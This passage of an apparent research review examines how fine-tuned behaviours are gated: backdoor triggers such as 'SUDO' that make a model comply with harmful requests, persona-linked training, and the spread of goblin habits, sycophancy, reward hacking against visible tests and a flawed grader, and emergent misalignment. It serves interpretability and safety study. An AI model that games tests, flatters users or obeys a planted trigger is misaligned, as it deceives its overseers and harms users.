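The three studies are therefore compatible. The payload reuses the machinery for writing French or German, while the gate is probably new, because the model had to learn to recognise phrases that meant nothing to it. This reuse is limited by how well the model already writes the language. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data. In the 8B model, using SAEs trained on extra triggers, ablating latents could stop the switch to German, but steering almost never caused it.

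### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Kulumba and colleagues warn that backdoors added by fine-tuning may work differently. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied three of these in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 1,000 examples, about a tenth of which contained the trigger:

- A trigger sentence made the model label world news as sports.
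- "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request made it give a fixed refusal.
- "SUDO" anywhere in a harmful request made it comply.

Yu and colleagues first trained probes to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using the last token's activation. From layer 1 onwards, the probes were 90–100% accurate. They take this as evidence of "backdoor features", but the triggered prompts contain extra words, which a probe might detect just as well in a model without a backdoor. Running the same probes on the original models would have shown how much fine-tuning added to their accuracy.

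Next, they looked for the attention heads responsible. They averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, inserted that average into runs on clean prompts, and measured how much more likely the backdoor answer became. They ablated the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total. They also added up those heads' average outputs to make a "backdoor vector", which they added to or subtracted from the last token's activation at a single layer. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the backdoor behaviour appeared, using the best layer for the vector:

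| Model | Backdoor | Trigger present | Trigger present, heads ablated | Trigger present, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | News label | 100 | 10 | 2 | 48 |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100 | 70 | 5 | 66 |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 76 | 4 | 0.4 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 | News label | 92 | 31 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100 | 91 | 25 | 48 |
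| Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance | 79 | 54 | 56 | 27 |

With no trigger and no vector, the behaviour never appeared. Vectors made from random heads had little effect, so the choice of heads matters. But the results vary widely, and the abstract reports the best ones. It says ablating about 3% of heads cuts the success rate by over 90%, which is true of two of the six backdoors. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the 2026 version, repeats this claim in its abstract.

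Yu and colleagues counted the backdoor as suppressed whenever the exact refusal sentence was missing. A replication of their fixed-refusal experiments, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, subtracted the vector from Llama-2 at the layer that looked best on this measure and found that 69.5% of the answers were still refusals, slightly reworded. The replication then measured suppression by how often the model gave good answers again, relative to how often it did so without the trigger. At the best layer for the new measure, suppression fell from 95% to 46% in Llama-2 and from 75% to 28% in Qwen. For head ablation in Llama-2, it fell from about 30% to 1%.

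If the vector were a gate, carrying the signal that the trigger is present, subtracting it should make the model answer as though there were no trigger. A reworded refusal suggests instead that the gate stayed on and the subtraction disturbed the payload. The method also favours payload heads, since it ranks heads by how much they promote the backdoor answer. But the vector stopped working after layer 27, so it does more than promote particular words directly. Adding the vector to the original models, as Ward and colleagues did with their backtracking direction, would help settle whether it is a gate.

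Different backdoors may pass through some of the same heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that in the most sensitive layers, forcing a single head to attend equally to all earlier tokens cut backdoor success by 38–60% across several kinds of trigger. Yu and colleagues usually had to remove many heads for a comparable effect, so backdoors may be more concentrated in some models than in others. Even where backdoors share heads, they may share only a route to the output and detect their triggers in different ways.

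Testing whether a planted trigger attaches to an existing feature requires tracking features from the original model into the backdoored one. In 2024, Anthropic published a method for this in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online interpretability journal. The method fine-tunes a single SAE dictionary in stages, using different combinations of model and data, to separate changes caused by the new model from changes caused by the new text. It was better than an early crosscoder at isolating the features of a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour. The crosscoder also found those features, but could not separate them from many unrelated differences between the models.

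### A condition without a new detector

Fine-tuning may not need to teach a model to detect a trigger. The clearest example is a backdoor from Wang, Engels and colleagues. Adding the same vector to every prompt made Gemma 3 12B choose risky options only when the trigger was present, about as reliably as a LoRA adapter did.

The vector contains no information about whether the trigger is present, so the original network must supply the condition. A short calculation shows how attention could do this, as Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest. In each head, token j's score is the dot product of the last token's query, W_Q h, and token j's key, W_K xⱼ, where h and xⱼ are the two tokens' activations. If we ignore scaling and normalisation, adding s to h changes that score by

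Δⱼ = (W_Q s) · (W_K xⱼ).

Attention depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not affect it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) states that, in steering generally, a change to the query affects attention only if Δⱼ differs between tokens. Although the vector s is constant, the keys vary, so s can raise the scores of the trigger's tokens without changing the others.

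For example, suppose a head can attend to 21 tokens. Twenty score 0, and the trigger token scores −1. The trigger then gets e⁻¹/(20 + e⁻¹), or 1.8%, of the attention. If s raises the trigger's score by 5 without changing the others, its share rises to 73%, and the head copies mostly the trigger token's value to the last token. If that value pushes the model towards risk, the model will choose the risky option. When the trigger is absent, no token has the matching key and the head behaves much as before. The vector could also push directly towards safe choices on every prompt, and the trigger's value would outweigh that push when the trigger is present.

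The trigger's value could favour risk without being trained to, because each token has a different value in every head and some of these values may happen to push slightly towards risk. Training would only have to find a vector that makes the last token attend to them.

Patching the original queries back in stopped the trigger from working, which shows that the behaviour depends on changes to the queries. This result does not show that the new queries direct attention to the trigger's tokens, or that the values at those tokens push the model towards risk. Measuring attention to the trigger would test the first claim, and replacing only the trigger tokens' values would test the second.

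Steering vectors do not usually seem to work by redirecting attention. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) steered models' refusals while holding their attention patterns fixed, and the steering worked almost as well. Blocking the vector's effects on attention values or on the MLPs weakened the steering much more. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a vector near the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its reasoning, and found that it acted mainly through the MLP and directly on the output. However, these behaviours are unconditional. A vector that makes a model refuse more often has no trigger to detect, so it has less need to redirect attention.

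On the harder test of reporting the backdoor, the vector and LoRA both scored below the original model. Both methods had handled new examples of the risk task, so they had not merely memorised their training prompts. But because LoRA also failed, we can't tell from this result whether a constant vector is too simple to support self-report.

If the attention explanation is correct, the gate consists entirely of what pretrained heads already represent about the trigger, which could be an accidental property with no obvious meaning. Wang, Engels and colleagues did not identify this property. The explanation predicts that another phrase whose tokens have similar keys and values in the relevant heads will also produce risky choices, even if it looks nothing like the trigger.

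### Meaningful triggers and arbitrary strings

A fine-tune is most likely to reuse an existing feature as its gate when one strong feature already separates the triggered prompts from the rest. In the linear account of training, such a feature dominates the read direction. Meaningful triggers usually have such a feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues could often recover a common word such as "Norway" from an adapter's read direction. In the Voldemort model of Haselhorst and colleagues, prompts about Harry Potter stood out from ordinary prompts even though the model had been trained on near-miss negatives not to respond to them.

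An arbitrary string has no existing feature of its own, so the model has to learn a combination of features for words and word fragments. For example, a model already represents "quartz" and "ledger", but it probably has no concept that covers "Quartz ledger:" and excludes "Basalt ledger:". Khilar's small models seem to combine such features in their early layers, much as Gaperon assembles its Latin phrases in layers 3–7. We expect a gate built this way to leak onto prompts with similar wording, whereas a gate based on a concept should leak onto prompts with a similar meaning.

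It isn't always obvious which kind of trigger one has. "Current year: 2024" looks like a fixed string, but it also states a date, and in the replication the backdoor responded to inputs related in meaning. "SUDO" comes from a computer command that runs a program with administrator rights, so a model might already associate it with permission. Because a string that seems arbitrary to its designer may already have meaning for the model, predicting the gate requires checking what the original model represents.

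A fine-tune can reuse existing mechanisms for the payload whenever the model can already produce that behaviour, whatever the trigger. We therefore learn little about how the model detected the trigger by finding familiar features behind a French continuation or a refusal.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, using adapters with word triggers and code triggers, but their text generator may simply have worked badly on the codes. A better test would train the same payload into two copies of one model, one with a meaningful trigger and one with an arbitrary string, and include near-misses for both. If the account here is right, features measured before fine-tuning should predict which new prompts activate the backdoor with the meaningful trigger. Individual features should be much less predictive for the arbitrary string, and researchers would also need to know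 how the model combines them.

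## When a behaviour is trained under one persona, does it attach to that persona or to the assistant in general?

The prompt "You are a nurse" differs from a trigger like "Quartz ledger:" because it also gives the model a character to play. During training, the assistant plays a nurse, so the checklists may attach to the nurse or to the assistant in general. If they attach to the assistant, they will also appear under other system prompts and with no system prompt.

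### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt describing an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds more likely, to train its models to adopt this personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the scoring unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem.

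Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. When OpenAI investigated a larger rise in GPT-5.4, it found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. But the other third came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, where OpenAI had never applied the reward. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

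We would expect equal proportional growth if training added the same push towards "goblin" on every prompt. A model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a constant c to the score of a rare word multiplies its probability by about eᶜ, whatever the probability was before. A push of 1.1 would triple the rate of goblins both under the Nerdy prompt and everywhere else. If the Nerdy prompt started with a much higher rate, it would still account for most of the goblins, even though training had not made the push depend on the prompt.

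Other figures suggest a more graded spread across personalities. Learn AI Repeat's *ChatGPT goblins*, a newsletter article, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default, and fell for Efficient and Professional. If these figures are right, the habit grew most in the personalities most like Nerdy, as it would if a feature such as "playful" switched it on.

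OpenAI also describes a way for a behaviour to spread without a broad gate. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Suppose the checklist model had a perfect "nurse" gate, and its developer collected its answers, dropped the system prompts and trained a new model on them. The new model would write checklists for everyone because its training examples would include checklists without the nurse prompt. The goblins could have spread in the same way if some of the reused answers appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks direct transfer and reuse both contributed, but doesn't estimate how much each did.

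Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation from evolutionary biology to describe how such habits grow. In one training step, the average level T of a trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how much of the trait an answer has and ω is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. For example, if 2% of answers mention goblins and a step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely, the share rises to 3%. A trait can grow in this way just because it accompanies high reward. In one experiment, a small Qwen model answered arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and training rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the tests.

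The equation holds for any set of prompts, including those without the Nerdy prompt, but we have to measure ω on those prompts to use it. So the equation can't predict whether a reward under one persona will change the model's answers under another, which depends on what the personas have in common inside the model.

### The default persona

Without a system prompt, a chat model usually answers as its default persona, a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training elicits and refines the assistant.

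In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona in the activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and averaged its activations over the responses for each role. These averages varied most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles like evaluator and consultant at the other. The default persona was close to the consultant end.

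When the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the chat model's responses, its main persona directions were nearly identical to the chat model's. This suggests that the differences between personas are pretrained features, which could control when a fine-tuned behaviour switches on. However, the responses already expressed the roles, so the base model only had to recognise them. Persona directions account for 19–34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses. Much of the rest probably reflects the responses' topics and wording.

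### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that the default persona influences the model's behaviour under every system prompt, and that each prompt adds a "local" persona on top. On their account, training under a prompt that elicits something close to the default changes the default persona itself, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts. Training under a prompt that elicits a distant persona mostly changes the local persona, so the behaviour stays with that persona.

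A preliminary experiment motivated this idea. Qwen3-4B was trained, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. With a system prompt instructing it to refuse such requests, the trained model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted 0%. The default tendency to refuse can also persist despite an instruction to misbehave. When prompted to accept everything, the original model accepted only 76.1% of harmful requests.

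In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours:

- mentioning goblins;
- keeping mathematical reasoning short;
- sycophancy, which meant praising users and confirming their answers, even wrong ones;
- reward hacking, which meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

The experiments used a separately trained LoRA adapter for each combination of model, behaviour and system prompt. With 15 system prompts per behaviour, this produced 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", several characters (an angel, a journalist, an echo of extinct societies) and a jumble of random words.

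They then tested each fine-tuned model under its own training prompt and under the others. Let B(t; s) be how often a model trained under prompt s shows the behaviour under prompt t. The narrowness of the behaviour is

Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(t; s) over the other prompts t,

leaving out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. A model that mentions goblins in 64% of answers under its training prompt and 2% elsewhere has a narrowness of 62 points. A narrowness near zero means that the behaviour is about as common under other prompts. (For the length of reasoning, they used the percentage by which answers were shorter under the training prompt.)

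They measured persona distance in the original models, before any fine-tuning. For each system prompt s, they gave the model 10,000 passages of web text as user messages and averaged its activations at the last token before the answer. They compared this average, μ(s), with the average for no system prompt, μ(∅):

d(s) = 1 − cos(μ(s), μ(∅)),

averaged over nine middle layers.

The further a training prompt was from the default, the narrower the behaviour tended to be. The Pearson correlation, averaged across behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for roughly half the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. (The abstract mistakenly describes the correlation as being between narrowness and similarity.) Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few very distant prompts may contribute much of the effect. Zhao and colleagues use distance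 to rank training prompts, not to estimate how far a behaviour will spread.

The linear account of training offers a simpler explanation for the correlation, one that needs no hierarchy. Each model was trained with only one system prompt and therefore no negatives, so the behaviour should spread to prompts that resemble it. If the default is close to most other prompts, a training prompt near the default will also be close to them, and its behaviour will spread widely.

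One could distinguish the two explanations using two test prompts that are equally far from the default, only one of which is similar to the training prompt. The behaviour should spread more to the similar prompt if only similarity matters, but the difference in spread between the prompts should be much smaller if the behaviour spreads through a shared default persona. The published correlations use only the distance from the default, so they fit both explanations.

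### Where the condition enters the model

Zhao and colleagues also used activation patching to find which tokens each behaviour depends on. The researchers ran the fine-tuned Qwen models under their training prompts and, at one layer, replaced the activations on some tokens with those of the original model on the same input. They patched either the assistant header, which is the same few formatting tokens just before the model's answer in every conversation, or the system prompt and the formatting tokens that introduce the user's message.

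When the goblin behaviour was narrow, restoring the original activations on the system prompt removed much of it, while restoring them on the assistant header had little effect. In the model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", where the behaviour spread widely, the effects were reversed. Reward hacking depended on the header in most models, but the system prompt mattered more in those where reward hacking was narrower. In the helpful-assistant model, restoring the header's original activations at a single layer reduced reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

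These results fit the hierarchy, with local personas at the system prompt and the default persona at the header. But they show which tokens the behaviour depends on without showing that it depends on a persona. A behaviour that depends on the tokens of one system prompt will be narrow whether or not those tokens describe a persona, because other prompts contain different tokens. The header is the same in every conversation, but its activations also carry information about the system prompt, so a behaviour that depends on the header could still switch on only under some system prompts.

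### Moving a persona towards the default

To test whether distance affects narrowness, Zhao and colleagues changed the distance before training each behaviour. They used their "Playful" prompt, which is the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They first trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under this prompt as it would have with no system prompt. They then trained each behaviour under the same prompt, as before.

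For comparison, they also trained the model to respond to the Playful prompt as it would to other characters. In a further control, they changed its responses to a different prompt, "Echo", leaving Playful alone. The table gives the distance between Playful and the default after the first stage, and the narrowness of each behaviour after the second:

| First stage | Distance | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
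|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful to Amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful to Angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful to Competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo to Amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving Playful to the default increased the spread of all three behaviours more than any control did. Sycophancy and reward hacking became almost as common under other prompts as under Playful. The same treatment also reduced narrowness for two other training prompts, so narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the distance themselves.

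The controls make this result harder to interpret. Moving Playful towards Amnesiac, Angel or Competitor also brought it closer to the default and reduced narrowness. That might be because these characters are themselves closer to the default, but any extra training on web text might have a similar effect. The Echo control barely changed the distance, yet sycophancy's narrowness fell by 9 points and reward hacking's rose by 7.5, so changes of that size can occur for reasons unrelated to distance. Moving Playful to the default produced larger reductions, of around 20 points, but the reductions from moving it towards the other characters were mostly not much larger than the changes under Echo.

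The goblin result is harder to explain. Moving Playful to the default removed 94% of the distance at the last token, but the narrowness of the goblin behaviour only fell from 61.9 to 51.3. Training could evidently still tie the behaviour to one of the two prompts. A small distance at the last token therefore does not guarantee that a behaviour will spread, perhaps because the tokens of the two system prompts still differ and the behaviour can depend on them.

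When Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to mention goblins under part of the Nerdy prompt, without the extra first stage, the model mentioned them almost only under that prompt. Similarity between Nerdy and the default is therefore not enough to explain why the habit spread in ChatGPT. The comparison is loose, since they used example answers instead of reinforcement learning and much smaller models.

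Another experiment suggests how the spread might have started. Zhao and colleagues first trained a behaviour with no system prompt, then trained it again under one of three persona prompts. For goblins, adding the first stage reduced the average narrowness after the second stage from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of this is the habit persisting from the first stage, which alone put goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts. But the second stage raised that to 68.0%, although all its examples used the persona prompt. Without the first stage, the same persona training put goblins in 0.4% of answers under other prompts.

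So a habit that already exists in the default persona can grow there when a developer trains it under another persona. This can happen even if the first stage of training teaches a different behaviour. Training on goblins with no system prompt reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy training from 20.7 points to 7.4 and moved the persona prompts closer to the default. In ChatGPT, reused answers may have given the default persona some of the goblin habit, after which the effect of further rewards under the Nerdy prompt would have spread more easily. Reuse and a shared persona could then have reinforced each other.

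### Holding the default persona in place

If a behaviour spreads by changing the default persona, preventing that change should keep it narrow. Zhao and colleagues tried this with persona-preserving regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + average over x of KL(f₀(· | ∅, x) ‖ f(· | ∅, x)).

Here L_task is the usual loss under the training prompt, x is a user message, ∅ means no system prompt, f₀ is the original model, and f is the model being trained. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is small when the model's responses without a system prompt stay as they were. It doesn't directly restrict responses under any other prompt.

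The researchers tested the penalty with "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, since behaviours trained under that prompt spread widely. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour under the training prompt and, on average, under others:

| Model | Behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, penalty | Other prompts, penalty |
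|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Goblins | 56.0 | 39.4 | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reward hacking | 69.0 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Goblins | 60.1 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward hacking | 87.9 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |

Mixing the original model's responses without a system prompt into the training data worked about as well as the penalty. Those responses act as negative examples, and like the penalty, they reduce the influence of features that the training prompt shares with the default. The behaviour also became rarer under characters that the penalty never covered, such as a noir detective, which suggests that those characters share the same features. This supports the idea of a component common to many contexts, but it doesn't show that the component is a persona.

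Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and it ran without an error. The training prompt described an expert Python programmer. After ordinary training, the model exploited the flaw in 42–55% of its answers under four prompts, including one that forbade reward hacking. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four, and accuracy was 43–45%, about the same as with ordinary training. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning, which keeps the model close to the original under the training prompt, also eliminated the hacking but lost most of the gain in accuracy. With an inoculation prompt, which asked for hacking during training, the model still exploited the flaw in 23–45% of its answers.

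The new penalty prevented the model from learning to reward hack even under the programmer prompt, rather than confining the hacking to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happened because reinforcement learning can only reward exploits that the model happens to try, and the penalty made it less likely to try them. If so, a restriction on the default persona affected what the model did as a programmer, so the two personas must share something. But because the model never learned to hack, the experiment cannot show what would have determined when the hacking switched on.

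### Is it the persona or the prompt?

The main weakness of the Persona Hierarchy Model is that it measures a persona by an average activation, which includes every effect a system prompt has on the last token, such as changes in topic, tone and expected length, as well as the character. Even the jumble of random words has a "persona distance". Two prompts can be equally far from the default for entirely different reasons, and a designer needs to know those reasons to predict which new prompts will trigger the behaviour.

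Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice, with one of four triggers as the system prompt, and then tested it on general questions. When the trigger was an arbitrary session number, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with the trigger and 48.8% under other prompts. When the trigger was the persona of a homunculus (an artificial being made by alchemy), the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. The persona was the better trigger, as their model predicts, but it also changes the activations in many ways that a number does not. The penalty reduced misalignment under other prompts to between 2.1% and 4.6% for all four triggers, so even the session number could work as a trigger when training included the penalty.

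*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of character. It fine-tuned two large chat models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, to write short stories about people, then tested the models in ordinary conversations. In some stories, a helpful character started talking about bees whenever someone said not to do something. In others, a dismissive character talked about crows in the same situation. The assistant picked up the helpful character's habit more often. When a system prompt made it unhelpful and dismissive, it was more likely to pick up the dismissive character's habit.

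All the training examples were requests for stories, so the format of the prompt cannot explain this preference. The assistant's tone might explain it, because polite answers use many of the same words as polite characters. Another experiment makes that less likely. Its characters were identical except that some had links to elite universities and others to less prestigious ones, and these links played no role in the stories. The assistant adopted more habits from the elite characters than from the others. It seems to represent itself as more similar to them, although the researchers inferred this from behaviour and did not look for a feature inside the model.

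A habit can also keep its original trigger when it transfers from a character to the assistant. In another set of 6,000 stories, 100 contained a helper who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. So a behaviour may depend on at least two things. The assistant's resemblance to a character affects whether it acquires the habit, and a feature such as "the user has insulted me" determines when the habit appears.

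### Predicting the spread from topic to topic

A trained behaviour can also spread across topics while the persona prompt stays the same. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied this in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to agree excessively with users about legal or medical matters. They then measured the same trait on other topics, such as cooking and home repairs. They call each trait a persona, but they defined it by the models' answers and did not measure it in the activations.

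The rate on a new topic followed the rate on the training topic closely:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_train).

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 16% into −1, 50% into 0 and 84% into 1. For example, with invented values of 0.6 for the slope β and −0.5 for the intercept α, a model that gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions would be predicted to do so on 31% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate were 84%, the predicted rate for home repairs would be 54%.

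Each pair of topics has its own line relating how strong the behaviour is on the training topic to how strong it is on the other topic, and models of different sizes and families fall on roughly the same line. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, the line explained 97% of the variation. Changing the learning rate, LoRA rank or length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread to the other topic only by weakening the behaviour on the training topic too.

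The harder test was to fit the line on four models and predict the fifth. The median R² (the share of variation that the prediction explains) was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, with typical errors of about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line's predictions were worse than simply using the fifth model's average rate for every prediction. The worst result was for OLMo-3-7B when it was trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, partly because its rates on cooking hardly varied.

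A simple threshold model would produce such lines. Suppose each prompt in topic d has a score, and the trait appears when the score exceeds a threshold θ_d. Training of strength t raises the average score to k_d·t, and the scores of individual prompts vary around that average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ_d. The rate is then

p_d = Φ((k_d·t − θ_d)/σ_d),

so Φ⁻¹(p_d) rises in a straight line as t increases. Plotting one topic against another also gives a straight line, with slope

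β = (k_new/σ_new) / (k_train/σ_train).

If the scores vary equally in both topics, the slope is how much of the effect of training carries over to the new topic. In the linear account, that depends on how much the two topics' activations overlap. But Mukherjee and colleagues also found roughly straight lines when they trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, so the pattern is not specific to personas and is weak evidence of which feature the model uses.

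The slope also depends on which layers training changes. For unsafe advice, Mukherjee and colleagues found a lower slope in all ten pairs of topics when they updated only the last three layers than when they updated only the first three. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with the last layers and 0.63 with the first. But the practical benefit was usually small. Among pairs of models with nearly equal rates on the training topic, updating the last layers gave a lower rate on other topics in 63% of comparisons, with a median difference of 2 percentage points. The difference tended to be larger when training had worked well. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, because the trait was about as common on new topics as on the training topic.

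Steering did not explain the effect of the layers. Adding a direction for unsafe advice worked best in the middle of the network, and the slope showed no consistent trend with the layer of the intervention. The layer where a direction most easily produces a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how far the behaviour will spread when that layer is trained.

A developer can measure persona distance before fine-tuning, but can fit a probit line only after fine-tuning several models and testing them on both topics. If the threshold model is right, the original model's activations should help predict the slope for a new pair of topics. Researchers would have to measure the overlap in the layers that training will update and check whether this overlap accounts for differences in slope between early and late layers.

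## Where does the behaviour appear when the gate is not the intended condition?

Researchers can find where a fine-tuned behaviour switches on without looking inside the model, by trying prompts that separate the candidate gates, such as the pharmacist and the tax adviser for the checklist model. Many such experiments use emergent misalignment, because most of its standard test questions (such as "hey I feel bored") have little to do with the harmful training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found models that answer these questions well but give harmful or extreme answers when the prompt contains a reminder of that data. They call this conditional misalignment. They measured no activations, so we have to infer the gates from which reminders trigger the bad answers.

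### Fish, cooking or the sea

One of their datasets ties the harm to a topic. Its recipes for fish or seafood contain a poisonous ingredient, and its other recipes are safe. After fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on it, they asked the standard questions in pairs, with and without a mention of fish or the sea. None of the questions was a request for a recipe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to a question about making money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one about a seafood dinner party. It gave no misaligned answers to the matching questions that didn't mention fish or the sea.

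A gate for fish dishes should hardly respond to questions about the maritime industry, so "fish and the sea" describes this gate better. But questions about boats may just give a model more chances to make dangerous suggestions. Training another model with the poison in the non-fish recipes would test this. If the topic is the gate, that model's maritime answers should be no worse than its others.

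The boundary also differs between models. According to the appendix, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several generic questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, although the main text reports no misalignment on generic questions at any mixture.

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and tried a cooking sentence as well as a marine one. The model gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time with no added sentence, 7.5% with an everyday sentence, 17.8% with the marine sentence and 25.3% with the cooking sentence. So "fish" is at most part of this model's gate. The cooking result is surprising because four fifths of the cooking examples in training were safe. In the linear account of training, though, the safe examples may have had too little effect to remove "cooking" from the read direction.

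Mai and Kaczér's main experiments control the form of the prompt better. They fine-tuned the same model on bad security, legal or medical advice, mixed with ordinary safe examples. Then they put one sentence about the user's situation before a standard question. In one pair, the user is either changing admin passwords or labelling spice jars, and then asks how to make a quick buck. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

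| Bad advice in training | No added sentence | Everyday sentence | Sentence on the training topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.9 | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| Legal | 2.9 | 1.7 | 41.9 |
| Medical | 5.6 | 11.7 | 58.2 |

Both kinds of sentence describe a situation, so most of the difference must come from the topic. Some of the misaligned answers may just be the trained behaviour, bad advice about something the user mentioned in passing. But the misalignment rates were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4% on prompts that a judge model did not classify as asking for advice on that topic.

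The gate does not seem to depend on topic alone, though. When Mai and Kaczér put sentences from everyday conversations before half of the safe training examples, misalignment after a sentence on the training topic fell to 6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%. The same examples without those sentences had no such effect. If the model had tied the harm to the topic alone, everyday sentences should have made little difference. Perhaps it had partly tied the harm to having a sentence before the request. Or the new examples may have taught it to answer the request and give less weight to the sentence before it. This study also measured only behaviour.

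### A format or a sentence form

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the resulting models with a system prompt asking for the answer in a template formatted as a Python string, and left the questions unchanged. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under this prompt. Without it, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

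The template combines the topic of programming with the format of code. A note that the user is a professional Python programmer supplies only the topic, and it raised misalignment in GPT-4o less than the code templates tended to. The gate therefore seems to respond to programming in general, and more strongly to text laid out as code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Only 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were then misaligned, so benign data can weaken the behaviour even when the data lacks the triggering format.

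A related dataset contains the same insecure code, but the user explicitly requests it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When text about preparing materials for a class surrounded each question, the average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. The added text also contained a template slot and a note about legitimate purposes, so any of the three could have caused the increase. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

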